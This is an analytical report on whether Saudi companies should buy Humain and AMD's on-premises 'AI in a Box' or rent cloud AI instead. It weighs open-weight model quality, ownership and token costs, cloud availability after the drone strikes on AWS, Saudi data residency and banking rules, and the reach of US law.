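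Independent measurements broadly back both AMD's supporters and its critics. The research firm SemiAnalysis continuously benchmarks AI chips, and its *AMD Instinct MI355X* calls the chip AMD's sharpest challenge yet on performance per dollar. The chip matches Nvidia's B200 in memory speed, has more memory, and costs less per hour to rent. Its drawbacks, according to SemiAnalysis, are high power draw and the immaturity of ROCm's software for serving models. These findings concern the MI355X in data centers, where specialists tune the software, so they are weak evidence of how well an MI350P would work for a company new to AI. AMD's own figures for the MI350P were still preliminary estimates in May 2026.

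A turnkey product could spare the buyer most of this trouble. If Humain chooses a few models, tests them on the exact hardware and delivers updates, the customer doesn't need to understand ROCm. AMD already gives partners free software for this, the Enterprise AI reference stack, which includes ready-packaged models and tools for monitoring GPUs and sharing them among teams. Humain could build on it, but neither company has said that the box uses it.

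### Humain's own models and programs

Humain could also run its own products on the box, including the Arabic-first model ALLaM, another model called humain-m3, and its business software, HUMAIN ONE. Neither company has confirmed any of them for AI in a Box.

At 4 bits, a single MI350P could hold any model of up to about 200 billion parameters and still have more than 40 GB for conversations, so memory would probably not be an obstacle. Quality in Arabic matters more to a buyer. A Saudi bank that wants to answer customers in their own dialect may find a smaller model with good Arabic more useful than a larger one that is better at programming. It could find out by renting GPUs and testing ALLaM and two or three open-weight models on a few hundred real questions before buying anything.

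Humain OS, due in 2027, would add functions if it were released for the box. According to MENA Startup Digest, Humain is building it on Linux, an open-source operating system, and plans to include search by meaning and agents that can operate a computer.

### How far open-weight models trail closed ones

A company can't install Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT or Google's Gemini on its own machine unless the model's owner makes a special arrangement, so it will mostly depend on open-weight models. Many of the models in Raschka's list have Apache or MIT licenses, which permit commercial use with few conditions. Others have their own terms, and one 314-billion-parameter model from Motif Technologies has a non-commercial license.

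Open-weight models are good, but they reach the same benchmark scores later than closed models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the delay using a combined index of benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. For each open-weight model, it finds when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337 points, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, had 323 points and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, had 368 points.

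The delay grows until the next open-weight release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4. Earlier, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind.

Other estimates are mostly a little higher. The research group Epoch AI, which combines benchmarks in its own index, found an average delay of four months since January 2026. A forum post, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found that open-weight models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private ones. One plausible reason for the difference is that public questions get into training data, which raises a model's score without making it more useful. The private tests are probably the better guide for a company with unusual documents and tasks.

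Kimi K3.1 Pro's results are similarly split. 问舟 reports that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. But on Agent Arena, which rates models from real users' sessions, it came 13th overall and first among open-weight models.

A lag of a few months behind closed models may not matter much for a beginner's first project. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models by the length of task they can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It put open-weight models about 4.4 months behind and concluded that either kind "does the job" for tasks under eight hours. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and the measure it used counts a task length as within reach when the model succeeds half the time, which would not satisfy a bank. Still, finding a clause in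 a contract or summarizing an inspection report takes a person minutes, and open-weight models have been able to do such work for some time.

The size of the machine also affects how far a company trails the best closed model. Kimi K3.1 Pro needs something like the eight-GPU MI355X server. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which take 550 GB at 4 bits, so it would fit on eight air-cooled MI350P cards. By Raschka's measure, a company that ran Ergo on this easier server would be about six months behind, instead of three with Kimi. A company with only one or two cards would have to use models of perhaps 30 to 300 billion parameters, which presumably trail further, though none of these estimates measures them separately.

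The buyer can at least replace the model without replacing the machine. If small models keep improving, a two-card box bought in 2026 will give better answers in 2027, provided someone installs the new model and checks that it still does the company's work. A company that needs the best available model for long programming jobs or difficult analysis will have to rent access to a closed one, but may still use its own machine for everything else.

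## What it costs to own a machine instead of renting one

A Saudi company can pay for AI in three ways. It can buy a machine and run an open-weight model on it, or rent GPUs by the hour and run the same model there. It can also use a provider that runs both the hardware and the model and charges for each token the model reads or writes. This is called API pricing because programs reach the service through an API (application programming interface). It is also the usual way to pay for closed models such as Claude and GPT.

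*Cost-Optimal Foundation Model Deployment Portfolio for Transportation Management* (2026) gives a formula for the monthly cost of each. In words:

*By the token = questions × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)*

*Rented = hourly price × number of GPUs × hours*

*Owned = price per GPU × number of GPUs ÷ lifetime in months + electricity*

A company that pays by the token pays almost nothing in a quiet month, while one that rents a GPU pays for every hour of the rental, even when the GPU is idle. These formulas leave out staff, who can cost an owner as much as the hardware.

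### What companies can rent in the kingdom

Humain rents out Nvidia B300 and AMD MI355X GPUs. Customers were already using more than 90% of its B300 cloud when it launched at LEAP, according to Middle East AI News (2026), and Humain plans to have about 35 megawatts in operation by mid-2027. High utilization keeps Humain's cost per hour down, but new customers may have to wait for capacity.

Microsoft and AWS are due to join Google and Oracle, which already run cloud regions in Saudi Arabia. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Microsoft to Make Its Saudi Arabia Datacenter Region Available in November* (2026) reported that Microsoft planned to open its region in November. On November 28, Microsoft's own list of regions still marked it "coming soon". The software firm ifynx, which builds apps for Saudi clients, checked each provider that day for *هل أصبح Azure متاحاً في السعودية؟* (2026). It did not treat the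 label as evidence of a delay, because such lists often change only on the day a region opens, but it advised companies not to set a launch date that depends on Microsoft's region until the region opens. AWS's region is on track for December.

| Service | What it offers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Humain, Nvidia | B300 GPUs | Running, nearly full at launch |
| Humain, AMD | MI355X GPUs | Running |
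| AWS | General cloud region | Due in December |
| Microsoft | General cloud region, Dammam | Promised for November, still "coming soon" on November 28 |
| Google | General cloud region, Dammam | Running since 2023, sold through the reseller CNTXT |
| Oracle | General cloud regions, Jeddah and Riyadh | Running |
| Think Grid | Dedicated Nvidia machines in Riyadh, by monthly subscription | Running |
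| BytePlus and Mobily | General cloud region, Riyadh | Planned |

A new cloud region may not offer the latest GPUs or every model the provider sells elsewhere. Microsoft had published no list of services for its Saudi region by late November. AWS and Humain plan up to 50 megawatts of dedicated AI capacity, but only by 2028, according to Fast Company Middle East's *LEAP 2026 reveals the direction of Saudi Arabia’s next AI strategy* (2026). For now, a company that needs recent GPUs inside the kingdom will probably have to go to Humain, whether it rents or buys.

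### When an owned GPU beats a rented one

The comparison with hourly rental needs two formulas:

*Hourly cost of owning one GPU = (purchase price ÷ lifetime hours + power + support and staff per hour) ÷ number of GPUs*

*Break-even utilization = hourly cost of owning one GPU ÷ hourly rental price*

Lifetime hours include nights and weekends, because the machine loses value whether or not anyone uses it. The renter is assumed to pay only for useful hours. If owning a GPU costs $2 an hour around the clock and renting one costs $4 an hour, the two cost the same when the company needs the GPU half the time.

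AI in a Box has no published price, so this example uses a server with eight of AMD's MI350X GPUs as an illustration. It is larger than many beginners would need, but it has a public price. Servermall's *Supermicro AS-8126GS-TNMR 8NVMe* listed it in November 2026 at €340,291 before tax, or about $400,000 at an assumed exchange rate of $1.18 to the euro. Servermall's price for a server with eight Nvidia B300 GPUs was more than twice as high. Newegg's *Supermicro GPU A+ Server (AS -8126GS-TNMR-G1)* lists an older AMD server with eight MI325X GPUs at $261,601, so $400,000 for the newer one is plausible. Shipping to Saudi Arabia would be extra.

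- **Hardware:** over four years, or 35,040 hours, $400,000 comes to $11.42 an hour.
- **Power:** the server draws at most 15.75 kilowatts, and air conditioning might bring that to 21. Saudi businesses will pay 35 halalas (hundredths of a riyal) per kilowatt-hour from January 2027 for anything above 6,000 kilowatt-hours a month, according to Al Watan's *تعرّف على تفاصيل التعريفة الجديدة لخدمة الكهرباء بالمملكة* (2026). At 3.75 riyals to the dollar, the server costs $1.96 an hour to run at full power.
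- **Support and staff:** $100,000 a year, or another $11.42 an hour. This is an assumption, meant to cover a repair contract and part of an engineer's time.

The total is $24.80 an hour, or $3.10 for each GPU.

The reports of Humain's services give no hourly price, so the example assumes a rental price of $4 an hour, based on prices for Nvidia's B200, which is roughly comparable with AMD's current chips. Large GPU clouds charged $3.70 to $5.90 an hour for the B200 in June and July 2026, according to *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* (2026). Break-even utilization is then $3.10 ÷ $4, or 77%.

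| Utilization | Owned, per useful GPU-hour | Rented, per GPU-hour | Owned, per year | Rented, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $31.00 | $4.00 | $217,000 | $28,000 |
| 40% | $7.75 | $4.00 | $217,000 | $112,000 |
| 80% | $3.87 | $4.00 | $217,000 | $224,000 |

At 10% utilization, owning costs nearly eight times as much as renting. At 80%, owning is slightly cheaper, but the $7,000 saved each year would hardly justify the trouble of owning a server.

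The result depends heavily on how long the machine stays useful and how much attention it needs. This table gives the break-even utilization for other assumptions, with the rental price still at $4:

| Support and staff per year | 3-year life | 4-year life | 5-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 72% | 60% | 53% |
| $100,000 | 89% | 77% | 70% |
| $200,000 | 125% | 113% | 106% |

If break-even utilization is above 100%, owning costs more than renting even if the machine runs constantly. With no support or staff costs, a server that lasted four years would still need 42% utilization to break even. A renter also needs people to install the model and maintain the application, so the staff figure should count only the extra work that comes with the hardware. Interest on the purchase price would raise the break-even utilization, and the old server's resale value would lower it.

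The rental price matters just as much. At $5.90 an hour, the top of the B200 range, break-even falls to 53%. But AMD's chips tend to rent for less than Nvidia's. SemiAnalysis's cost model puts the MI355X at about $2.10 an hour at the retail level. At that price, which reflects a large data center's economies of scale, this owner could never break even. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) supports the general size of the ownership estimate. It puts the cost of an eight-GPU B300 system at $1.013 million over five years, including power, cooling and maintenance, or about $2.90 per GPU-hour.

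Electricity is only 8% of the example's cost, so the tariff rise in January will matter little. The current business rate in Marafiq's *power tariff* is 32 halalas, and the increase adds about two cents per GPU-hour. Saudi Electricity Company's *Bills and Consumption* lists a special rate of 18 halalas for cloud computing, which gives cloud providers a small advantage.

Smaller machines can be worse value, because staff costs don't shrink with the number of GPUs. For the two-card machine that would serve fifty office workers, $100,000 a year in staff costs comes to $5.71 per GPU-hour, before any hardware costs. A small AI in a Box can therefore compete with rental only if it needs very little staff time. This may be the best commercial argument for a turnkey product, provided Humain can support many identical boxes with one team and charges customers less as a result.

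### Why a first project leaves the machine idle

Office workers are at their desks for about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so a machine that only they use can't exceed 24% utilization. That is far below nearly every break-even point in the example.

A trial uses much less than that. The company might begin with one department while its programmers are still connecting the model to the document system, and some staff stop using it after trying it twice. The machine also has to be big enough for the busiest hour, perhaps when a dozen people upload contracts before a deadline, so most of its capacity is idle for the rest of the day.

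A renter can avoid most of this. Renting one GPU for 160 working hours a month costs $640 at the example's price, while the owned server costs about $18,100 a month. The server has eight GPUs, but a beginner who needs only one gets no benefit from the other seven.

Some companies can fill the idle hours. A bank could have the model read years of scanned correspondence overnight, and a manufacturer that runs three shifts already works through the night. Several departments or subsidiaries could also share one machine. But a company first needs to know which jobs are useful, and the buyers that Humain and AMD describe are still working that out.

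### Paying by the token

Owning a machine is harder to justify for a company that only wants answers from a model, because it can pay by the token instead. Suppose fifty employees each ask twenty questions a day and each question uses 3,000 tokens, counting the documents and the answer. That is 3 million tokens a day, or 63 million in a month of 21 working days. The monthly bill is about $38 at $0.60 per million tokens, a price for a cheap model, and $315 at $5 per million.

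Some research makes ownership look much better than this. In *A Cost-Benefit Analysis of On-Premise Large Language Model Deployment*, Pan, Chodnekar and colleagues (2025) compared nine open-weight models running on a company's own Nvidia GPUs with commercial services such as GPT-5 and Claude. For each pair, they estimated how many tokens the GPUs could produce in a month of eight-hour working days, what the commercial service would charge for that many, and how many months of those charges would cover the GPUs and their electricity. The estimates range from 0.3 to 69 months. A $2,000 consumer GPU running a 32-billion-parameter model would pay for itself in just over two months against GPT-5, while $240,000 worth of GPUs running the trillion-parameter Kimi K2 would take almost six years.

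The quick paybacks depend on the machine running at full capacity throughout the day. The calculation also includes only the price of the GPUs, not the rest of the server or the staff to run it. Pan and colleagues recommend the small setup to firms that use fewer than 10 million tokens a month, but the two-month payback is based on about 127 million. At 10 million, the same formula gives a payback of more than two years.

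Low volume has an even larger effect in *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), a guide for small firms. A company that processes 1 million tokens a day on one RTX 5090, a consumer GPU from Nvidia, would need 8,772 days, or 24 years, to recover the hardware's cost. The time shrinks in proportion to use. At the fifty employees' 3 million tokens a day, it would be about eight years, which is longer than any company should expect to keep a GPU. At 30 million, it would be under ten months.

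Whether owning is cheaper also depends on how many questions arrive each second. *Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (2026) finds self-hosting cheaper than commercial services at any volume in a simple calculation that assumes fully used hardware. After adjusting for utilization, it finds that self-hosting Mixtral, an open-weight model, is cheaper than using Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro or Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 only above about 1.5 to 2 requests per second. Fifty employees would each have to ask 108 questions an hour to reach 1.5 per second. Models that fit on one GPU break even at less than one request per second, provided the company already has the GPU and shares the rest of the server with other work.

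Renting a GPU around the clock can also cost more than buying tokens. *Reproducible LLM Inference Benchmarking* (2026) prices one Nvidia A100, an older data-center chip, at $3.07 an hour, or $2,241 a month. To break even, the GPU would have to produce 3.7 billion tokens a month against a service that charges $0.60 per million, or 14.9 billion against one that charges $0.15. It produced only about 288 million at 70% utilization. That is roughly 157 tokens per second, which is slow for a chip that could serve many users at once, so the comparison probably makes self-hosting look worse than it is. But even ten times the output would not reach the lower break-even point.

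Owning becomes cheaper at very large volumes. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a conversational assistant that handles on the order of 10 million exchanges a year. Each exchange can involve up to three calls to the model, with about 8,000 tokens of input per call. Its developers estimate that a commercial API would cost about $6 million a year, against $200,000 for their own hardware and power. The API estimate uses list prices with no discount, and the hardware estimate leaves out the cost of engineers, but neither adjustment is likely to close a thirtyfold gap. A Saudi bank with millions of customers might reach such volumes once its assistant was successful, but is unlikely to do so during the first trial.

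Programming agents fall in between, and the answer depends on who else shares the machine. *Inference Economics of Enterprise Coding Agents* compares a developer's $8,785 bill for Claude with an open-weight model on four B200 GPUs at a rental-equivalent $16 an hour. Reserving the GPUs around the clock cost $10,752, while paying for 160 working hours cost $2,560. The lower figure applies only if somebody else pays for the remaining hours. The Claude setup also processed nearly 17 times as many tokens, so each token was cheaper through the API. The projected saving for 100 developers, $256,000 a month instead of $879,000, multiplies one developer's costs by 100, so it is a weak guide to what a real team would spend.

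Agents are still the most likely reason for a beginner's use to grow quickly. If agents multiplied the fifty employees' tokens by 100, the monthly bill would be about $3,800 at $0.60 per million tokens and $31,500 at $5. The owned server in the example costs about $18,100. Owning would then save money only if a cheap model wasn't good enough and the server could handle the load.

### Predictable bills and leases

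Some companies may accept a higher average cost in return for a fixed one. AMD makes this argument for its MI350P card, warning that cloud services can bring "unpredictable costs". An agent stuck in a loop over a weekend can run up a large token bill in the cloud, while on the company's own machine it wastes some electricity and slows down other users. A firm that sets its budget once a year may prefer the slowdown to an unexpected bill. It could also put a spending limit on its cloud account, which gives much of the same protection without a server.

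A lease would remove the large upfront payment. Think, an AI infrastructure company, already offers a similar arrangement in Riyadh. Its Think Grid customers pay a monthly subscription for a dedicated machine with four Nvidia GPUs and 384 GB of GPU memory, and Think looks after the hardware, according to Fast Company Middle East. Humain and AMD haven't said whether they will lease AI in a Box.

Leasing doesn't solve the problem of low utilization, because the fee is the same in an idle month. The length of the contract matters more. A company that could return the box after six months would lose six monthly fees if the trial failed. If it had to sign for four years, it would be nearly as committed as a buyer, as it would be with a long-term contract for rented GPUs. A fair comparison would therefore compare a short lease with hourly rental, and a long lease with the discounted price of GPUs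 reserved for several years.

### Outages and the strikes on AWS

Cost comparisons usually assume that the rented service keeps working. In early March 2026, during the US-Iran war, drones hit two AWS data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it (Bloomberg, *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain*, 2026). AWS described structural damage, power outages, and water damage from firefighting, and advised customers to move their work to other regions (Fortune, 2026). Hancock (2026), in *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment*, calls these the first military attacks to directly target and disrupt a major US technology company's data centers. The strikes continued until early April. AWS expected repairs to take several months and suspended some billing in the meantime, Tom's Hardware reported.

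Cloud companies divide a region into availability zones, separate data centers that can take over from one another after a fire or power cut. Many customers had prepared for an accident of that size, but TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* explains that the strikes took out two of the three zones in the UAE at the same time, so the standard backup plans failed. Customers are responsible for keeping their own copies farther away. The new AWS and Microsoft regions in Saudi Arabia will also have three zones each, so a careful customer there would also want a copy in another region, if Saudi data rules allow it.

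A machine in the company's own building would have kept working through the strikes in the UAE and Bahrain, and would keep working if an internet cable were cut, as long as the documents and programs it needed were in the building too. For a factory that uses AI to check products on the line, this could be worth more than any saving on GPU-hours.

But a failed air conditioner in August or a long power cut could shut down a single machine within minutes. The Supermicro server in the example has six power supplies, three of them spare, which helps when one breaks but not when the grid fails. After a fault, a cloud provider can usually move a customer to another server, while the owner of a single machine has to wait for a technician and parts. An oil company also can't assume that its own site would be safer than a data center in a war.

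An owner could prepare for an emergency by keeping a copy of its data elsewhere and arranging to run the same open-weight model on rented GPUs. It would pay little until it needed the GPUs, but it might not get them if hundreds of other companies wanted GPUs on the same day. Humain's Nvidia cloud had less than a tenth of its capacity free at launch. If Humain keeps AI in a Box in its own data centers, the customer is as exposed to the loss of a data center as it would be with any other cloud.

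## What Saudi data rules require

Companies that sell AI hardware in Saudi Arabia also cite the law. The invitation to IDC and AMD's dinner in Riyadh described a national model that "already mandates data residency under the Personal Data Protection Law". Data residency is a requirement to store or process data inside a particular country. If the claim were true, any Saudi company with customer records would have a legal reason to keep its AI in the kingdom.

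That law lets companies send personal data abroad on certain conditions, so the claim about it is wrong. Other Saudi rules require some data to stay in the country, mainly government data and the records of banks and insurers. None of the main rules requires a private company to run AI on its own premises.

### Personal data

Saudi Arabia's *Personal Data Protection Law* applies to anyone who processes personal data in the country, and to anyone abroad who processes the data of people living there. The Saudi Ministry of Investment's English text (2025) defines personal data as anything that could identify an individual, directly or indirectly, including names, bank card numbers, photos and videos. The law covers a bank's customer files and a factory's camera footage of its workers, but not a pump's temperature readings.

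The first version of the data protection law, issued in 2021, banned most transfers abroad, and the government loosened it in March 2023. *International Personal Data Transfers under Saudi Arabia's Data Protection Law* (2025), an article by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that investors still tend to think Saudi Arabia requires personal data to stay in the country. The original ban may explain this belief. The article also explains how companies can lawfully send personal data abroad.

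Under Article 29, a transfer must serve a permitted purpose, such as carrying out a contract with the person concerned or providing them with a service. The transfer also can't harm national security or the kingdom's vital interests, the destination must protect personal data at least as well as Saudi law does, and the company must send only the data it needs to.

Companies can't easily check whether a destination country meets the law's condition. The Saudi Data and Artificial Intelligence Authority (SDAIA), which oversees the law, had not published a list of approved countries by November 2025. The law firm King & Spalding advises clients to use the European Union's list in the meantime.

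A company can also send data to a country that lacks adequate protection if it qualifies for an exemption, assesses the risks and adopts a safeguard. For example, a multinational can send payroll records to its headquarters under SDAIA's standard contract clauses. A company that provides a service directly to the people whose data it sends can use another exemption, but only if the recipient abroad holds an accreditation certificate and the transfer includes no sensitive data, such as health records.

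Suppose a Saudi retailer that isn't part of a multinational group wants to use an AI model running in the United States to answer customers' questions. It can't use the exemption for headquarters, so unless SDAIA accepts American data protection as adequate, it would probably need an AI provider with a certificate. SDAIA issued the rules for those certificates only in February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority issued rules*. *Saudi Arabia's Cross-Border Data Transfer Regulation* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, calls the transfer requirements "stringent".

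The retailer can avoid most of this trouble by keeping the data in Saudi Arabia. It could use its own server, Humain's cloud or an American company's Saudi cloud region, because the law doesn't distinguish by the owner's nationality. However, Article 29 also covers disclosure to "a party outside the Kingdom". If a provider's engineers in another country can open customer files to fix a fault, the retailer has arguably disclosed data abroad even though the files never moved. The same problem could arise with AI in a Box if a foreign supplier helps Humain maintain it.

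A company has the same duties over personal data on a box as in a cloud, and keeping the data in Saudi Arabia doesn't by itself allow the company to use it for AI. Article 10 generally limits personal data to the purpose for which the company collected it. The exceptions include consent and, for data that isn't sensitive, the company's legitimate interests. People can also require a company to destroy data it no longer needs. Deleting records from a database is fairly easy, but if the company has trained a model on them, it may have to retrain the model to remove one person's data.

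### Government data and critical infrastructure

The National Cybersecurity Authority's controls used to come much closer to a general residency rule. They apply to government agencies, their affiliated companies, and private companies that own, operate or host critical national infrastructure. Such infrastructure consists of facilities and systems whose loss could seriously damage essential services, the economy or national security. The 2018 version required all of these organizations to store their information inside the kingdom. The authority's *Essential Cybersecurity Controls* (2024) removed the requirement.

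The authority made the same change for cloud companies. Its earlier rules required providers serving these organizations to run everything from inside Saudi Arabia, including backup sites, monitoring and support. The annex to the National Cybersecurity Authority's *Cloud Cybersecurity Controls* (2024) removes both relevant provisions, and the authority announced the update on its website in July 2025.

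These organizations still can't send their data wherever they like. The authority handed responsibility for this to SDAIA's National Data Management Office, which the organizations must now consult first. Another law firm's analysis, Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia's Essential Cybersecurity Controls 2024 (ECC-2)* (2025), notes that a separate cabinet resolution, number 555, still covers hosting government data in the kingdom. Industry-specific rules also remain in force.

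The authority is stricter about staffing. An organization under its main controls must fill every cybersecurity position with a full-time Saudi professional. Cloud providers under its rules must also employ Saudis in the cybersecurity jobs at their data centers in the kingdom. An American provider can comply by hiring Saudi staff, so these staffing rules don't require the operator itself to be Saudi.

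The telecom regulator, the Communications, Space and Technology Commission (CST), has its own rules for cloud services, last updated in October 2023. Baker McKenzie's *Data localization and regulation of non-personal data* explains that registered providers and their customers must keep public bodies' data in Saudi Arabia unless another Saudi law expressly allows a transfer. The ban covers even temporary copies and backups. Without such an exception, a ministry could not keep a spare copy in Europe to protect against an attack like the ones on AWS in March. According to Baker McKenzie, a provider also needs consent from CST and the customer before it moves any data abroad.

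CST classifies providers by the data they may handle. According to CST's *Registered Cloud Computing Services Providers*, a Class C provider can serve individuals, private companies and non-profits, and can hold government data that is already public. More sensitive government data can require a different class. Registration doesn't appear to depend on Saudi ownership, since Google and Oracle already run cloud regions in the country. The Cloud First Policy restricts new government data centers, which discourages civilian ministries from installing a box on their own premises.

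### Banks, insurers and business records

The Saudi Central Bank (SAMA) has the most direct rule about where a private company can run its computing. Its cybersecurity framework applies to banks, insurers, finance companies and credit bureaus. *Cloud Computing* (2017), which is still in force, requires these companies to get SAMA's approval before they sign a cloud contract. In principle they should use only cloud services located in Saudi Arabia, and a service abroad needs explicit approval. The provider can't use their data for its own purposes, must keep it separate from other customers' data, and must return it and then delete its copy when the contract ends. The financial company must also have the right to audit the provider.

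SAMA exempts a company's own internal cloud from these rules. A bank that bought AI in a Box and ran it with its own staff would therefore not need cloud approval, which may be the product's clearest legal advantage. The advantage shrinks if Humain runs the machine for the bank, because remotely managing a machine that reads customer records could well count as outsourcing, even if the machine is on the bank's premises. SAMA's separate outsourcing rules, which RegAlert reproduces, call for due diligence, approval and continuous monitoring. For an important activity, the bank must also be able to show SAMA how it assessed its options.

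A few rules require companies to keep ordinary business records in Saudi Arabia. Baker McKenzie lists tax regulations that apply to companies' books and an insurance code that applies to customers' personal data. The Labor Law comes closest to an on-premises rule, since it requires employers to keep certain staff records at the workplace, but electronic copies on an office computer are enough.

### Drafts and recent changes

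The draft Global AI Hub Law would create exceptions for foreign data rather than new duties for Saudi companies, so it would matter little to a Saudi manufacturer choosing a server. CST published the draft for consultation on April 14, 2025. According to Clyde & Co's *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction* (2025), it would allow "data embassies", which are data centers in Saudi Arabia that host a foreign body's data under a foreign country's law. In one of the three proposed types of hub, the foreign government would run the site alone.

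The government does not appear to have adopted the law by early December 2026. *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*, by the data-center company Introl, expected a final text in early 2026. In June, Across Africa News' *The Data Sovereignty Paradox* (2026) still described the draft as under review. A July survey of new Saudi data and AI policies by the consultancy DGA Group, *Saudi Arabia's New Digital Economy* (2026), does not include it.

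The rules on personal data are more likely to change soon. DGA Group counted three consultations related to the data protection law in the months before its survey. SDAIA opened another on the law's implementing regulation on October 6, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Saudi Data and AI Authority closes consultation on proposed amendments*. Humain may have some influence on future rules, because it has signed an agreement with the communications ministry that covers work on the AI infrastructure industry's "regulatory and operational environment" (MCIT, 2026).

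### A bank, an oil company and a manufacturer

The table applies the rules to one company in each of the three industries Humain and AMD named at the launch. If Humain kept the box in its own data center, the column for a Saudi cloud would apply.

| Company and data | Box on its own site | Saudi company's cloud | Foreign company's Saudi region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank, customer records | Yes | Yes, with SAMA's approval | Yes, with SAMA's approval |
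| Oil company, reservoir data | Yes | Yes, if the provider may handle that class of data | Possibly, on the same condition; doubtful for state secrets |
| Private manufacturer, sensor readings | Yes | Yes | Yes |

**The bank** has the most rules to follow. Its records are personal data, and those on loans and repayments are also credit data, which the law requires explicit consent to disclose or use for a new purpose. The bank can probably argue that using a model to draft replies to customers about their accounts is part of the service. Using the same records to predict which customers will want a mortgage is harder to justify without asking them.

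Humain's cloud meets SAMA's location rule, and Amazon's and Microsoft's Saudi regions would too once they open, though SAMA could still object to a particular contract. To use a model that runs only abroad, the bank would need SAMA's explicit approval and have to satisfy Article 29. It could remove customers' names and account numbers first, but a detailed complaint can identify someone without either.

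The oil company's reservoir data consists of seismic surveys, pressures and flow rates. None of it identifies a person, so the data protection law doesn't apply. The cybersecurity controls almost certainly apply, because a major oil producer operates critical infrastructure. It would be covered whether or not it counts as a government body. Bird & Bird's *KSA* notes that the scope of the 2018 controls was a problem from the start, and it can be unclear whether a partly state-owned company counts as one.

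What the company can do with the data then depends on how the data is classified. Data that belongs to a public body has to stay in the kingdom, and a cloud provider needs the right registration to hold it. The National Cybersecurity Authority sets security measures for cloud customers at four levels, up to top secret, so its controls don't rule out the cloud even for very sensitive data. But King & Spalding mention separate requirements for highly confidential state secrets, and a foreign company's cloud region would be risky for those. If the reservoir data is only commercially sensitive, the oil company should ask the National Data Management Office before it uses a service abroad. Using either a box or an ordinary server on its own site avoids most of these questions.

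**The manufacturer** is almost free to choose where to process its data. Suppose it makes packaging and uses AI to detect failing motors from their vibrations. The readings aren't personal data, the factory isn't critical infrastructure, and neither SAMA's rules nor the ban on exporting government data applies, so the manufacturer could lawfully send the readings to a data center in Frankfurt. The cybersecurity authority encourages such companies to follow its controls but doesn't require them to. The software vendor Trio suggests that there may now be separate provisions for private companies outside critical infrastructure, so the manufacturer should check with the authority.

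The data protection law would apply if the system also recorded who was operating each machine, or filmed the production line with workers in view. The simplest solution might then be to remove the names or crop the workers out of the images. A manufacturer that supplies the government or an oil company may also have promised in its contracts to keep those customers' data in the kingdom.

### How far US law reaches

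US authorities may be able to obtain data that an American company stores in Saudi Arabia. In 2013, US prosecutors got a warrant for emails that Microsoft stored in Ireland. Microsoft refused to hand them over, and a federal appeals court ruled in its favor in 2016. Congress then passed the CLOUD Act in 2018, which requires communications and cloud providers under US jurisdiction to produce data in their "possession, custody, or control", wherever they store it.

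Prosecutors generally need a judge's warrant to get the contents of a cloud account, and the provider can challenge the order in court. The act has a special procedure for challenges based on foreign law, but only for countries that have an agreement with the United States, such as Britain and Australia. Saudi Arabia is not known to have one. In 2025 Amazon said that since it began counting in 2020, it had not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. The same year, a Microsoft executive told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. The risk is therefore small for most companies, but providers can't rule it out.

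Encryption helps less with AI than with storage. If a company encrypts its files and keeps the key, a cloud provider can hand over only scrambled data. But a model has to process text in usable form to answer a question about it. Some newer chips keep data encrypted in memory while processing it, which protects it better, but the customer still has to trust the chip's design and the provider's setup.

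The CLOUD Act doesn't apply to a machine just because its chips are American. AMD designs the processors but doesn't hold the buyer's documents. If the box is on the customer's site and only the customer's staff can log in, no American provider has any data to hand over. That would change if an American company managed the software remotely or received error logs containing pieces of users' questions. A company worried about this should ask before buying who has administrator accounts and where the logs go.

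Humain is a Saudi company, which makes an American order harder to enforce, but US courts can sometimes claim jurisdiction over a foreign company that does enough business in the United States. Humain's planned joint venture with AMD and Cisco makes its legal position less clear. A minority stake wouldn't by itself give either American company control over customers' data, but a US court might find such control if the venture hosted the box and Cisco's engineers administered it. The United States also has influence through its export rules, since it decides whether AMD may ship the chips.

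US law also lets the Treasury and Justice departments subpoena records from a foreign bank that has a correspondent account in the United States. This is an account at an American bank through which the foreign bank handles dollar payments. The subpoena can cover records kept abroad, including those of other accounts. A Saudi bank that needs such an account to deal in dollars would be open to such a subpoena even if it kept every record on a box in Riyadh.

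The Saudi state could still obtain data kept on a Saudi machine. Article 15 of the data protection law allows a company to disclose personal data to a public body that requests it for security purposes or to meet judicial requirements. This applies to data on the box, in Humain's cloud and in Amazon's Saudi region. If a company keeps its data away from American providers, only the Saudi government can demand it, rather than both the Saudi and American governments.

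## Whether computing power is what Saudi companies lack

When AMD, Cisco and Humain announced their joint venture in November 2025, they argued that Saudi companies are short of computing power. They cited the AI Readiness Index, Cisco's yearly survey of large organizations, in which 91% of Saudi organizations planned to deploy AI agents but only 29% had "robust GPU capacity". AMD (2025) presented this gap as a sign of "urgent need" for data centers. The three companies were promoting very large data centers, but the same gap could also be a reason to sell a company its own GPUs.

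### What the Cisco index measures

Cisco (2025) surveyed 8,000 senior managers responsible for AI strategy in 30 markets. All of them worked for organizations with more than 500 employees, so the index doesn't cover a factory with 200 workers. The survey was double-blind, which in market research usually means that respondents don't know who is paying for it and the sponsor doesn't know who they are. That makes respondents less likely to have answered to please Cisco.

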